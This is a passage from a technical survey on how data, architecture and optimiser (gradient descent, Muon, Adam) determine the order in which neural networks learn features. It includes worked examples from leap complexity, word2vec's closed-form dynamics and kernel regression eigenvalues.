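Timing is harder to predict. For dormant neurons of a given size, the formula gives a minimum wait proportional to 1/C³, so halving a coefficient multiplies the minimum by eight. The actual wait also depends on how long the neurons take to turn and how much they grew during earlier plateaus. Kunin and colleagues simulated their procedure from the network's own initial weights, and the simulation closely matched the real training curve. The mathematical analysis of the drops is less complete because it assumes that a whole group of neurons with the same frequency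 becomes active at once.

The order in this experiment comes from the unequal coefficients of the template. Earlier studies of modular addition used one-hot codes, in which each number has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. All the waves in a one-hot code are equally strong, so the formula does not predict that the network will learn one frequency before another.

### A learning order without a ranked spectrum

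Equal strengths don't always leave the order open. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied inputs made of d independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The covariance matrix of these inputs is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1. Consider two targets that depend on the same three inputs:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

g = x₁x₂x₃

The target g is the odd-or-even puzzle on three bits from Nam and colleagues' work. All three terms of f have a coefficient of 1, so neither the covariance nor the coefficients rank them. A network still learns f one input at a time, and much faster than it learns g.

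The reason is how the terms affect a neuron's weights, which start at about 1/√d, or 0.1 if d = 100. The term x₁ pushes directly on the weight for x₁, with a strength of about 1. The term x₁x₂ pushes on the weight for x₂ in proportion to the neuron's current weight for x₁, so this push starts at about 0.1. The term x₁x₂x₃ pushes on the weight for x₃ in proportion to the product of the weights for x₁ and x₂, so this push starts at about 0.01. Once the weight for x₁ has grown, the push on the weight for x₂ becomes strong, followed by the push on the weight for x₃. With g alone, all three pushes start at about 0.01, and no easier term strengthens them.

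Abbe and colleagues measure this with the leap of a function. They write the function as a sum of products and add the products one at a time, counting the new inputs in each. The leap is the largest count, for the order that makes this largest count as small as possible. The leap of f is 1, the leap of x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ is 2, and the leap of g is 3.

They conjecture that a network trained on a fresh example at each step needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a function with leap L, and never fewer than about d. With d = 100, this means about 100 steps for f and 10,000 for g, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Adding a term to the target can therefore speed up learning. The estimate for a product of six inputs is about d⁵ steps, but it falls to d² if the target also includes the product of the first three.

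In one simulation with d = 100, the target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, where each product included all the inputs of the previous one. A network with 300 neurons learned the products in that order. The stages took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. Training on the function f produced no plateaus. With d = 50, a two-layer network found all three relevant inputs in under 5,000 steps, so a network can learn in order even when its loss curve is smooth.

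The leap is still a property of the data. The coefficient of a product is the average of the target multiplied by that product, which we can calculate before training. But when d = 100, there are 161,700 possible products of three inputs, and a covariance matrix describes only pairs of inputs. The method also requires inputs that are independent and have equal variance, which isn't true of words or pixels.

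Abbe and colleagues have proved parts of the conjecture. They prove that for a broad class of algorithms, which use the data only through noisy averages, the number of operations required grows exponentially with the leap. They also prove that a two-layer network can reach the conjectured speed on certain nested products with normally distributed inputs. For that proof they trained one layer at a time and limited the size of the weights, though neither restriction was necessary in their simulations. They derived the separate plateau lengths only for leaps that increase during training, and only by changing the step size between stages.

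### How far the theory reaches in deep networks

Wide networks contain the solutions of narrow ones at any depth, but the analysis of what drives each stage covers only two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the same distinction applies within each layer of a deep network. The data should separate the stages if a unit's response is linear in its own weights, and the initial weights should separate them if the response is quadratic.

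Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove a law for the length of the first plateau in deep networks with smooth neurons and a single output. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the other layers start at ordinary size. The plateau then lasts for a time proportional to

1/Γ if r = 1

ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2

1/(Γ ε^(r−2)) if r is 3 or more

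Here Γ is the length of the vector obtained by averaging y·x over the data, where x is the input and y the correct output. Making the initial weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau tenfold when three layers start with small weights and a hundredfold when four do. The total number of layers affects only the constant factor.

Anyone can calculate Γ from a dataset, but the constant has to be measured, so this is a calibrated forecast. Rawal and DeWeese fitted the constant on a single MNIST condition. The formula then closely predicted the escape times on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for several targets and initial sizes.

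The law predicts when learning starts but not the order in which the network learns skills. Near the first saddle the network is almost linear, and a linear network with one output has only one mode to learn. If the target contains several nonlinear features, the network's correlations with all of them grow together in fixed proportions. For the target f, Γ is 1 and comes entirely from x₁. For g, Γ is zero and the law doesn't apply.

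Deep ReLU networks need a separate analysis because ReLU isn't smooth at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves that along the fastest direction out of the first saddle, the weights are nearly rank-one in the deeper layers, while a few early layers may have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the network then visits further saddles of gradually increasing complexity. Rawal and DeWeese also leave the later stages open, so neither proof covers the order in which a deep nonlinear network learns after it escapes the first saddle.

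## A different optimiser, which can reverse the order

A deep linear network learns strong modes first because gradient descent moves the weights furthest in the directions where the loss falls fastest. Gradient descent is one optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced another, which removes the strong directions' advantage.

### How Muon changes an update

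Each layer's weights form a matrix, so the layer's gradient is a matrix too. Muon first adds the gradient to a fading sum of earlier gradients, which is called momentum. It then splits the resulting matrix G into its singular patterns, G = USVᵀ, and sets every nonzero singular value in S to 1. This step is called orthogonalisation. The weights change by

W(t+1) = W(t) − η UVᵀ

If G has singular values of 0.9 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the weights 90 times as far along the stronger pattern as along the weaker one, while Muon moves them equally far along both.

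An exact decomposition at every step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates it by applying a polynomial repeatedly. In the version that DeepSeek-AI describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each of the first eight rounds turns a singular value x into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, and two more rounds with other coefficients settle the result near 1. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, but one of 0.000001 reaches only about 0.08 after all ten. The singular values that come up in training therefore affect how evenly Muon treats the directions. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracks these values in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion weights.

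Several developers use Muon for very large models. The Kimi Team used a stabilised version to train a 1-trillion-weight model on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). DeepSeek-AI trained a 1.6-trillion-weight model on 33 trillion tokens, using Muon for most of the network and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the rest. *Motif 3* (2026) lists Muon as the primary optimiser throughout training. Kimi (2026) trained Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, with a version that treats each attention head separately.

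Adam is also still in use. The recipe for a 375-billion-weight model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) sets weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) by a rule designed for AdamW. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) describes Adam and AdamW as the usual choice for language models.

### Two orders for the same modes

The exact theory covers a simplified Muon, spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and no momentum. With very small steps it becomes spectral gradient flow. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, solved its equations for deep linear networks. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath set this result beside the one for ordinary gradient flow in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Both of their theorems assume a two-layer network with whitened inputs and weights that start near zero, lined up with the modes of the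 data:

- Gradient flow learns the modes one at a time, from strongest to weakest, each in a time proportional to 1/s.
- Spectral gradient flow learns all the modes at once and at the same speed. It completes the weaker ones first, each in a time proportional to √s.

The second result takes only a few lines to derive. Let c and d again be a mode's strengths in the two layers. Under gradient flow, each grows at a rate that depends on s. Orthogonalisation replaces both rates with 1 for as long as the mode is incomplete:

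dc/dt = 1 and dd/dt = 1 while cd < s

Starting from zero, c and d both equal t, so the mode's strength is t² until it reaches s, at time √s. The table applies both theorems to the three modes from the earlier example, with a starting strength of 0.001 for gradient flow. The two optimisers use different units of time, so only the order and the ratios are comparable.

| Singular value | Gradient flow: 90% of full strength | Spectral gradient flow: 90% | Spectral gradient flow: complete |
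|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 4.55 | 0.95 | 1 |

The modes finish in reverse order, but no weaker mode overtakes a stronger one in absolute strength. At time 1 all three have a strength of 1, which is the full final strength of the weakest mode, half that of the middle one and a quarter that of the strongest. If a forecaster counted a mode as learned at a strength of 0.5, all three would be learned at the same time, 0.71.

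In the table of animals, the order of actual skills reverses. Gradient flow learns the birds' wings and feathers well before the trout's gills, but spectral gradient flow half-learns the gills at time 0.71 and the wings and feathers at 1.11. How often the trout appears no longer matters, because the learning time now depends on how strong the mode has to become, and showing the trout more often doesn't change the correct answer for it.

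Spectral gradient flow also has no plateaus, because an orthogonalised update has the same size however small the gradient is. For the same reason, the starting strength hardly affects the timing. But once a mode is complete, even a tiny remaining error triggers a full-sized update. Dragutinović and colleagues found that completed modes oscillate around their targets, even with momentum.

Adding layers narrows the gaps between completion times without changing the order. Vasudeva and colleagues showed that with L layers the completion time is proportional to the Lth root of s. The three modes finish at 4, 2 and 1 in a one-layer network, and at 1.41, 1.19 and 1 in a four-layer network.

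The proofs of the reversed order leave out momentum, which is part of the full Muon optimiser. When Vasudeva and colleagues simulated Muon with momentum on a linear model, it still learned the modes at similar rates. But *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* reports that Muon does worse at training language models without momentum, and that theory has not yet explained what momentum contributes.

### A handwritten digit and a bright pixel

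Dragutinović and colleagues tested full Muon on MNIST digits, each with one added pixel whose position revealed the label. A small convolutional network could learn to recognise the digit, the pixel or both, and they used four test sets to determine which it had learned.

| Test set | Example image | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | A 5 with the pixel for 5 | 5 |
| Digit only | A 5 with no added pixel | 5 |
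| Misaligned, scored by digit | A 5 with the pixel for 4 | 5 |
| Misaligned, scored by pixel | A 5 with the pixel for 4 | 4 |

Under stochastic gradient descent, the network relied on the digit alone for a long time, and it was equally accurate with and without the pixel until its digit-only accuracy peaked. Under Muon, the two accuracies separated earlier, so the network was already using the pixel when its digit-only accuracy peaked. On misaligned images, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent ended up following the digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Both networks still represented both features in their last hidden layer.

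Stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digit-only images when the pixel was dim, but Muon's peak was higher when the pixel was bright enough. This fits the theory, since a brighter pixel is a stronger pattern and stochastic gradient descent learns the stronger pattern first, while Muon learns the two together. Learning the stronger pattern first helps on digit-only images when that pattern is the digit and hurts when it is the pixel.

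The agreement is only qualitative. Dragutinović and colleagues assumed strengths for the digit and the pixel instead of calculating them from the images. They then compared the shapes of the curves that the theory implies for those strengths with the measured accuracies.

Vasudeva and colleagues did measure the spectrum in a similar experiment, where each digit had its usual colour in 99% of the training images. The strongest eigenvectors corresponded to colour, and shape only to weaker ones. As in the bright-pixel case, the strong pattern was the misleading one. Muon became accurate on unusually coloured digits sooner than two comparable optimisers without orthogonalisation. In another small experiment, a network classified organisms by their attributes. Gradient descent learned to separate plants from animals before it learned finer distinctions, while Muon learned broad and fine distinctions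 at a more even pace.

### What the network ends up knowing

The path a network takes during training can affect its final solution as well as when it learns each skill. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations, all connected through one shared hidden layer. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to output a fixed vector for each number, whatever the source and destination. They trained it on only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs.

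With stochastic gradient descent, the network also gave correct answers for the 35 combinations it had never seen, while with spectral gradient descent it fitted the training combinations perfectly but did poorly on the rest. A likely reason is that under gradient descent, a solution shared by many combinations is strengthened by all of them. It then grows faster than the separate solutions and leaves them no error to correct, an advantage that orthogonalisation removes.

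They found a similar failure with full Muon in a two-layer transformer. The transformer learned to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. It was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on a step of −2. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, it handled −2 almost as well as 2, but when trained with Muon, it did not. Introducing the steps gradually, in four schedules, didn't improve the result with Muon.

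But the advantage of stochastic gradient descent disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for language models), added layer normalisation, or placed ordinary layers after the attention layers. Transformer language models generally use all three, so this experiment is weak evidence about such models.

### Attention heads, where the order stays the same

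Muon doesn't always reverse the order. Dragutinović and colleagues analysed linear attention on the same rule-inference task as Kunin and colleagues. Under gradient flow, each head has a plateau lasting about 1/(λ²ε), where λ is the eigenvalue of the direction the head learns and ε is the head's initial size. Under spectral gradient flow, all the heads grow together. When the input contains many examples, each head finishes learning in a time proportional to λ^(−1/3), so heads with larger λ still finish first.

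With eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 1, the heads finish at 0.63, 0.79 and 1, so the head with the largest eigenvalue still finishes first. The gaps are much smaller than under gradient flow, where the plateaus for heads that start at the same size are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16.

This happens because spectral gradient flow finishes the mode with the smallest target first. In the whitened linear network, a mode's target is s. Here the network has to undo the scale of the inputs, so the target is 1/λ, which is smallest for the largest eigenvalue. Simply reversing the spectrum would therefore predict exactly the wrong order.

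The proof assumes that each head starts aligned with a single eigenvector. Gradient descent produces this alignment on its own, but Muon doesn't. In simulations of full Muon without the assumption, the heads still grew together. Dragutinović and colleagues leave open how the results change if the optimiser treats each head separately, as in Kimi K3.

### Where Adam falls

Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, which makes its effect on the singular values hard to derive. The one exact result is for a simplified Adam that uses only the current gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. In a diagonal linear network, the gradient matrix is zero off its diagonal, so replacing each diagonal entry with its sign is the same as setting every singular value to 1. Dragutinović and colleagues note that simplified Adam and spectral gradient descent then behave identically,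 so simplified Adam also completes the weakest modes first.

Full Adam often behaved more like Muon than like stochastic gradient descent. Like Muon, it could do worse than stochastic gradient descent on the digit-and-pixel task, and it failed on the unseen step around the circle. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network on pictures with a digit above a photograph, where the digit was a misleading clue to the label in 5% of cases. Muon did better on the hardest group of images early on, but Adam eventually did about as well. Adam did better than Muon on a task about how pairs of sentences relate. In small language models, Muon improved faster than Adam on both frequent and rare tokens.

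These experiments mostly measured accuracy on rare or difficult cases, which is only indirect evidence about the order of learning. In the more direct test with Liu and colleagues' two puzzles, Adam shrank the gap, but the network still learned the common puzzle first. So there is good evidence that Adam narrows the gaps between skills, but a full reversal has been proved only in the simplified case.

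### Learners that have practised on similar problems

A network's earlier training can also remove the usual order. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) first trained two-layer linear networks on linear regression problems with stochastic gradient descent. These networks learned strong modes before weak ones, as Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts.

Rabinowitz then trained an LSTM, a type of network with a memory, on a long series of such problems. Each had a new matrix to infer, and the LSTM saw examples one at a time and had to predict the next answer. After this training, it could learn a new problem from a few examples held in memory. It learned almost all the modes at the same time, much as an ideal statistical learner would. The same contrast appeared in nonlinear regression and in a simple reinforcement-learning task.

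The result concerns how the trained LSTM learns a new problem, not the order in which it acquired that ability during its own training. It still shows that the order can't be predicted from the problem alone, because the linear network and the LSTM were given the same kind of regression problem. Besides the data, a forecast has to specify the architecture, what the learner has already trained on, and the optimiser, including whether it rescales weights one by one, by matrix or by head. A developer knows all of this before training starts, so the forecast can still be data-only.

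## Word embeddings, where word counts predict which topics are learned first

The exact results so far concern tables and puzzles that researchers designed. Word2vec, a 2013 method for learning about words from ordinary text, is simple enough to analyze with the same mathematics. A close approximation of it has an exact solution, and the only information from the text used in that solution is how often words occur near each other.

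### What word2vec does

Word2vec represents each word by an embedding, a list of perhaps 200 numbers that start out random. During training it collects pairs of words that occur close together in the text, such as "river" and "valley". It also makes random pairs by drawing two words independently, with common words more likely to be drawn.

The network scores a pair by the inner product x of its two embeddings, computed by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−x)) for a real pair and ln(1 + e^x) for a random one. Gradient descent therefore raises x for words that often occur together and lowers it for words that rarely do.

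*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) derives the target values for the inner products. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the share of real pairs that consist of words i and j. Up to a constant, the target for x is ln(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), the pointwise mutual information. With 200 numbers per word, the network can't reach this target for every pair in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It can only approximate the target, and the target alone doesn't determine which approximation the network learns.

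### From the loss to a table of word counts

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) answered this by simplifying the loss. They replaced ln(1 + e^(−x)) with ln 2 − x/2 + x²/8, which is close to it when x is small. The approximation gives 0.318 at both x = 1 and x = 3, where the true values are 0.313 and 0.049. They call the simplified loss quartic because x² contains products of four weights.

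Doubling this expression and dropping the constant leaves x²/4 − x for a real pair and x²/4 + x for a random one. Words i and j form a real pair with probability Pᵢⱼ and a random pair with probability PᵢPⱼ, so together they contribute

Pᵢⱼ(x²/4 − x) + PᵢPⱼ(x²/4 + x)

Karkada and colleagues then multiply each pair's contribution by 1/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ), which reduces the influence of very common words such as "the". The result is smallest when x equals

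Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

These values form the target matrix M. An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as they would by chance, 2/3 if they occur together twice that often, and −2 if they never do. Pointwise mutual information is almost equal to the entry when two words occur together about as often as they would by chance, but it goes to minus infinity when they never do.

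Completing the square turns the total loss into

L = ¼‖WWᵀ − M‖² + constant

where W has one row per word and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. Training now amounts to matrix factorisation, the search for embeddings whose inner products come as close as possible to M. This is almost the two-layer linear network again, with M as the target and W serving as both layers.

The modes are the eigenvectors of M. If s is the size of a mode in the embeddings, its strength s² follows the S-shaped curve of the linear networks and levels off at the eigenvalue λ. It reaches about half of λ at the learning time

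τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/s²(0))

where s(0) is the starting size. Modes with larger eigenvalues come first, and a network with 200 numbers per word stops after the 200 strongest.

The solution assumes small initial weights but nothing about the structure of the text. Karkada and colleagues derive that random embeddings quickly line up with the modes and then follow the same curves, although they leave a fully rigorous proof of this to future work.

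### An example with four words

Suppose a text contains only four distinct words. "Government" and "minister" each make up 30% of it, and "desert" and "glacier" each make up 20%. The table shows what percentage of all real pairs each combination makes up.

| | Government | Minister | Desert | Glacier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 15 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Minister | 11 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Desert | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
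| Glacier | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

By chance, "government" and "desert" would account for 30% × 20% = 6% of pairs. They account for 2%, so their target is (2 − 6)/4 = −1. The same calculation for every cell gives M:

| | Government | Minister | Desert | Glacier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Minister | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Desert | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Glacier | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

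M has four modes. The learning times below assume s²(0) = 0.001.

| Mode | Eigenvalue λ | Learning time τ |
|---|---|---|
| Government and minister against desert and glacier | 2.86 | 2.8 |
| Desert against glacier | 1.00 | 6.9 |
| Government against minister | 0.30 | 19.0 |
| All four words together | −1.16 | Never |

The network first learns to separate politics from geography. At that point "desert" and "glacier" have practically the same embedding. They move apart next, and "government" and "minister" move apart much later. This is because "government" and "minister" occur near similar words, while "desert" occurs near another "desert" three times as often as chance and near "glacier" only as often as chance. A forecast based only on word frequencies might have gotten the order wrong, because "government" and "minister" are the more common words.

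The network can't learn the last mode because the eigenvalues of WWᵀ are never negative. This hardly matters in practice, because 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues for Wikipedia are zero or positive, far more than an embedding of 200 numbers can use.

### Two billion words of Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 1.58 million English Wikipedia articles containing 2.00 billion words. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words and gave each an embedding of 200 numbers. The predicted growth curves closely matched those of the simplified model, including their timing, even though that model was trained with random batches, finite steps and fairly large initial weights. The predictions also matched word2vec with its original loss and weighting well qualitatively, though there was some mixing between modes.

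The strongest modes correspond to common Wikipedia topics. The words closest to the first mode are names such as "Jones", "Scott" and "Frank", which suggests biography. The second mode is about government ("council", "republic") and the third is about geography ("located", "bay", "road"). War appears around the tenth or eleventh mode, and by the hundredth the nearest words no longer have an obvious theme.

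The simplified model also did nearly as well as word2vec on three standard tests. One tests analogies, and the other two, MEN and WordSim353, measure the rank correlation between the model's similarity ratings and people's. The last three rows involve no training and come from directly computing the best 200-number approximation of a matrix. "Positive" means that negative entries were set to zero.

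| Embeddings from | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Positive mutual information | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Mutual information | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The choice of approximation matters. Mutual information gives poor results because the fit is dominated by the huge negative values of words that rarely occur together.

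This forecast uses only the data. Building M and finding its modes took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with about two hours for an ordinary training run.

Word embeddings also often learn broad distinctions before fine ones. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) compared word counts with WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories. The value of M for two words fell roughly exponentially with the distance between them in WordNet. They prove that broader splits have larger eigenvalues in a regular tree of words with this property.

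By their fitted curve for organisms, a vocabulary of only "organism", "plant", "animal", "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" would give the plant–animal split an eigenvalue of about 2.7 and the bird–fish split about 1.8. From the same small start as before, the plant–animal split would take about 70% as long to learn as the bird–fish split. Saxe and colleagues had to assume a tree in their artificial data, whereas here the tree comes from measurements of real text.

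### The weighting of word pairs

The solution depends on how much each pair counts in the loss. Without the factor 1/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ), an error on "government" with itself would count three times as much as an error on "government" with "desert" in the four-word example. In general the loss is

L = ¼ Σ Gᵢⱼ(WWᵀ − M)²ᵢⱼ + constant

where Gᵢⱼ is the weight of the pair. The exact learning curves require G to be the same for every pair. If G is instead a product of one number per word, a formula still gives the final embeddings. For any other weighting, neither the final embeddings nor the path towards them is known, and even finding the best approximation is computationally intractable in general.

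Word2vec's usual settings come close to meeting the condition. For example, it skips many occurrences of very common words, which evens out the weights.

To find out which simplification matters more, Karkada and colleagues introduced them one at a time on a smaller collection of 41 million words. The quartic loss hardly changed how the modes grew, except that late in training it stopped the weights from growing indefinitely. The even weighting mattered more, because it separated the modes cleanly. There is therefore much less reason to trust the formula for methods with very uneven weighting.

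### Why analogies have no single emergence time

Word2vec is best known for solving analogies by arithmetic. If one takes the embedding of "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman", the word nearest the result is often "queen". This works when the difference between the embeddings of "woman" and "man" is about the same as the difference between those of "queen" and "king".

Karkada and colleagues found that these differences come mainly from a few strong modes. For verb pairs such as "went" and "going", many of those modes concern history or change over time. As the network learns more modes, the part of the difference common to all the pairs becomes clearer at first, then harder to distinguish from noise. Accuracy often still stays high because the embeddings also spread out, leaving fewer wrong answers near the right one.

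*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why several modes are necessary. In the paper's model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, female or plural, and each attribute independently affects which words occur nearby. If the target is the pointwise mutual information, each attribute has its own mode.

If the network has learned only the mode for gender, "king" and "man" have the same embedding, so "king" − "man" + "woman" gives the embedding shared by every female word. To single out "queen", the network must also learn the modes that separate it from the other female words. In simulations with eight attributes, accuracy reached 100% once the embeddings included all eight modes.

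On Wikipedia text, accuracy rose at different rates for different types of analogy, such as countries and their nationalities or adjectives and their superlatives. A single emergence time for "solving analogies" would therefore depend on the mix of questions and the accuracy threshold. A forecaster can still use M to predict a time for each type, by calculating the embeddings after each mode is learned and testing them.

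The modes are also hard to remove from the data. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences of all the word pairs in a given type of analogy, and accuracy barely fell. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the twelve months, whose embeddings form a circle. In embeddings of moderate size, the circle survives even when no sentence in the training data mentions two months. Many other words vary with the season, and their counts are enough to sustain the mode.

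### From word pairs to next-token prediction

A language model predicts each token from everything before it, so counts of word pairs leave out much of what it learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the approach by treating each whole context as a single item. Their matrix has a row for every word and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data, however often, and 0 if it never does. They then subtract each column's average.

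They call each mode of this matrix a concept. To calculate when a model learns it, they simplify the problem by treating each context's embedding as a free parameter, instead of computing it from the words, and by using squared error instead of cross-entropy as the loss. The model is then equivalent to a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs, which learns each concept in a time proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the concept's singular value. With cross-entropy, the modes affect one another and no exact solution is known, but in simulations the dominant modes still grew first.

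Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested the predicted order on a small two-layer transformer. The training sentences had the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". After 20 passes through the data, the model could tell attributes of animals from attributes of plants. It learned narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200. The result supports the predicted order from broad to narrow classes, but it doesn't test the predicted times.

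In the theory, weighting the training examples differently can also change the order in which concepts are learned. In one case where some classes had many more examples than others, giving the common examples less weight made all the singular values equal, and the simplified model learned every concept at the same time.

A single concept usually has no clear meaning, which makes skills harder to forecast. In a small set of contexts from children's stories, the first two concepts together picked out verbs, the third separated past from present tense, and the fifth separated forms ending in "-ing". The theory therefore suggests that a model recognises verbs before it distinguishes their tenses. Zhao and Thrampoulidis proposed this as a hypothesis and did not check it during training.

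For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, building the full matrix would have taken too much computation. Decomposing the model's finished embeddings instead revealed meaningful groups of words. This result shows that the embeddings have a similar structure, but it doesn't predict that structure from the training data. The theory also assumes that embeddings have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, while those of real language models have far fewer.

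Other evidence suggests that word counts matter most early in training. Nava and Wyart found the same broad-to-fine geometry in the output embeddings of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, though only after training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Read Out* that categories such as words for animals become readable from Pythia's output embeddings between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports that the embeddings of a 700-million-weight transformer first reflected which tokens come next, and only later which tokens had appeared earlier in the text.

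Word counts explain less as training goes on. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) measured how well models use a word in a description of the surroundings to predict the matching word in speech. Transformers relied on co-occurrence at first, but their later improvement did not follow it. Some concepts may also lack a single learning time, unlike the modes in the solved model, which each rise once and then stay at their final strength. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracked how strongly the loss acted on 12 linguistic concepts in two sizes of Pythia, and found that it acted on some of them repeatedly or throughout training.

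## Image data, where covariance predicts which functions are learned first

Pixel covariances largely determine the order in which kernel regression learns functions of images, even though classifying images requires nonlinear functions of thousands of pixels, whereas word2vec scores a pair of words with a simple product. Ordinary networks seem to follow a similar order.

### Kernel regression and very wide networks

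Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images. The kernel K(x, x′) is a formula for how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 when the distance between them is much larger than the width σ. With n training images x₁, …, xₙ, the prediction is

f(x) = w₁K(x, x₁) + … + wₙK(x, xₙ)

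and solving a set of linear equations gives the weights w₁, …, wₙ that fit the labels.

If a neural network is wide enough and suitably initialized, its weights stay close to their initial values during training, and its output changes almost linearly with them. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) describes this as the lazy regime, where the network behaves approximately like kernel regression. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one image changes the network's output for another. In most practical networks, the weights move enough to form new features, so kernel regression is only a first approximation.

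A kernel also has modes, but they are functions of the image. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ, and the target function is a weighted sum of the modes. In a lazy network under gradient flow, the error on each mode shrinks independently of the others, in a time proportional to 1/λ. Kernel regression has no training time, so its learning order is the order in which it learns modes as the amount of data grows. On average it recovers a share λ/(λ + κ) of each mode, where κ is the same for every mode and falls as the number of training images grows. Modes with larger eigenvalues therefore need less data.

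### From pixel covariances to the modes of a kernel

The usual way to find the modes is to compute the kernel for every pair of images in a large sample and decompose the resulting matrix. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) replaced this with a formula that needs only the kernel and the covariance matrix of the pixels. They call it the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution).

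Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Let z₁, z₂, … be an image's positions along the corresponding eigenvectors, each rescaled to have a variance of 1. The modes of the kernel are then approximately Hermite polynomials, such as z₁, (z₁² − 1)/√2 and z₁z₂. Terms like the −1 make the polynomials uncorrelated with one another when the data are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve in every direction. The eigenvalue of a polynomial is

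λ = c(k) · γ₁^a₁ · γ₂^a₂ · …

where a₁ is the polynomial's degree in z₁, a₂ is its degree in z₂, and k is the total degree. The degree coefficient c(k) comes from the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel it is proportional to 1/σ^(2k), so a wider kernel favours low degrees more strongly.

The reason is easiest to see for an image with a single pixel x. A wide Gaussian kernel is approximately a sum of powers of xx′/σ², each much smaller than the one before. The kth power adds one new function, the part of x^k that doesn't overlap with the lower powers. For Gaussian data these functions are the Hermite polynomials, and each extra degree multiplies the eigenvalue by γ/σ².

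Several proofs support the formula for Gaussian data. Karkada and colleagues proved it in two limiting cases, one of them a very wide Gaussian kernel. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, independently proved upper and lower bounds that agree with it. Rizzi and colleagues then proved that the formula becomes exact for polynomial kernels as the variance spreads over more and more directions.

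### A quadratic function before a linear one

Suppose the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2, and the degree coefficients are 1 for linear functions and 0.5 for quadratic ones. The last column shows how much of each function kernel regression has learned when κ has fallen to 0.2.

| Function | Degree | Eigenvalue λ | Share learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 83% |
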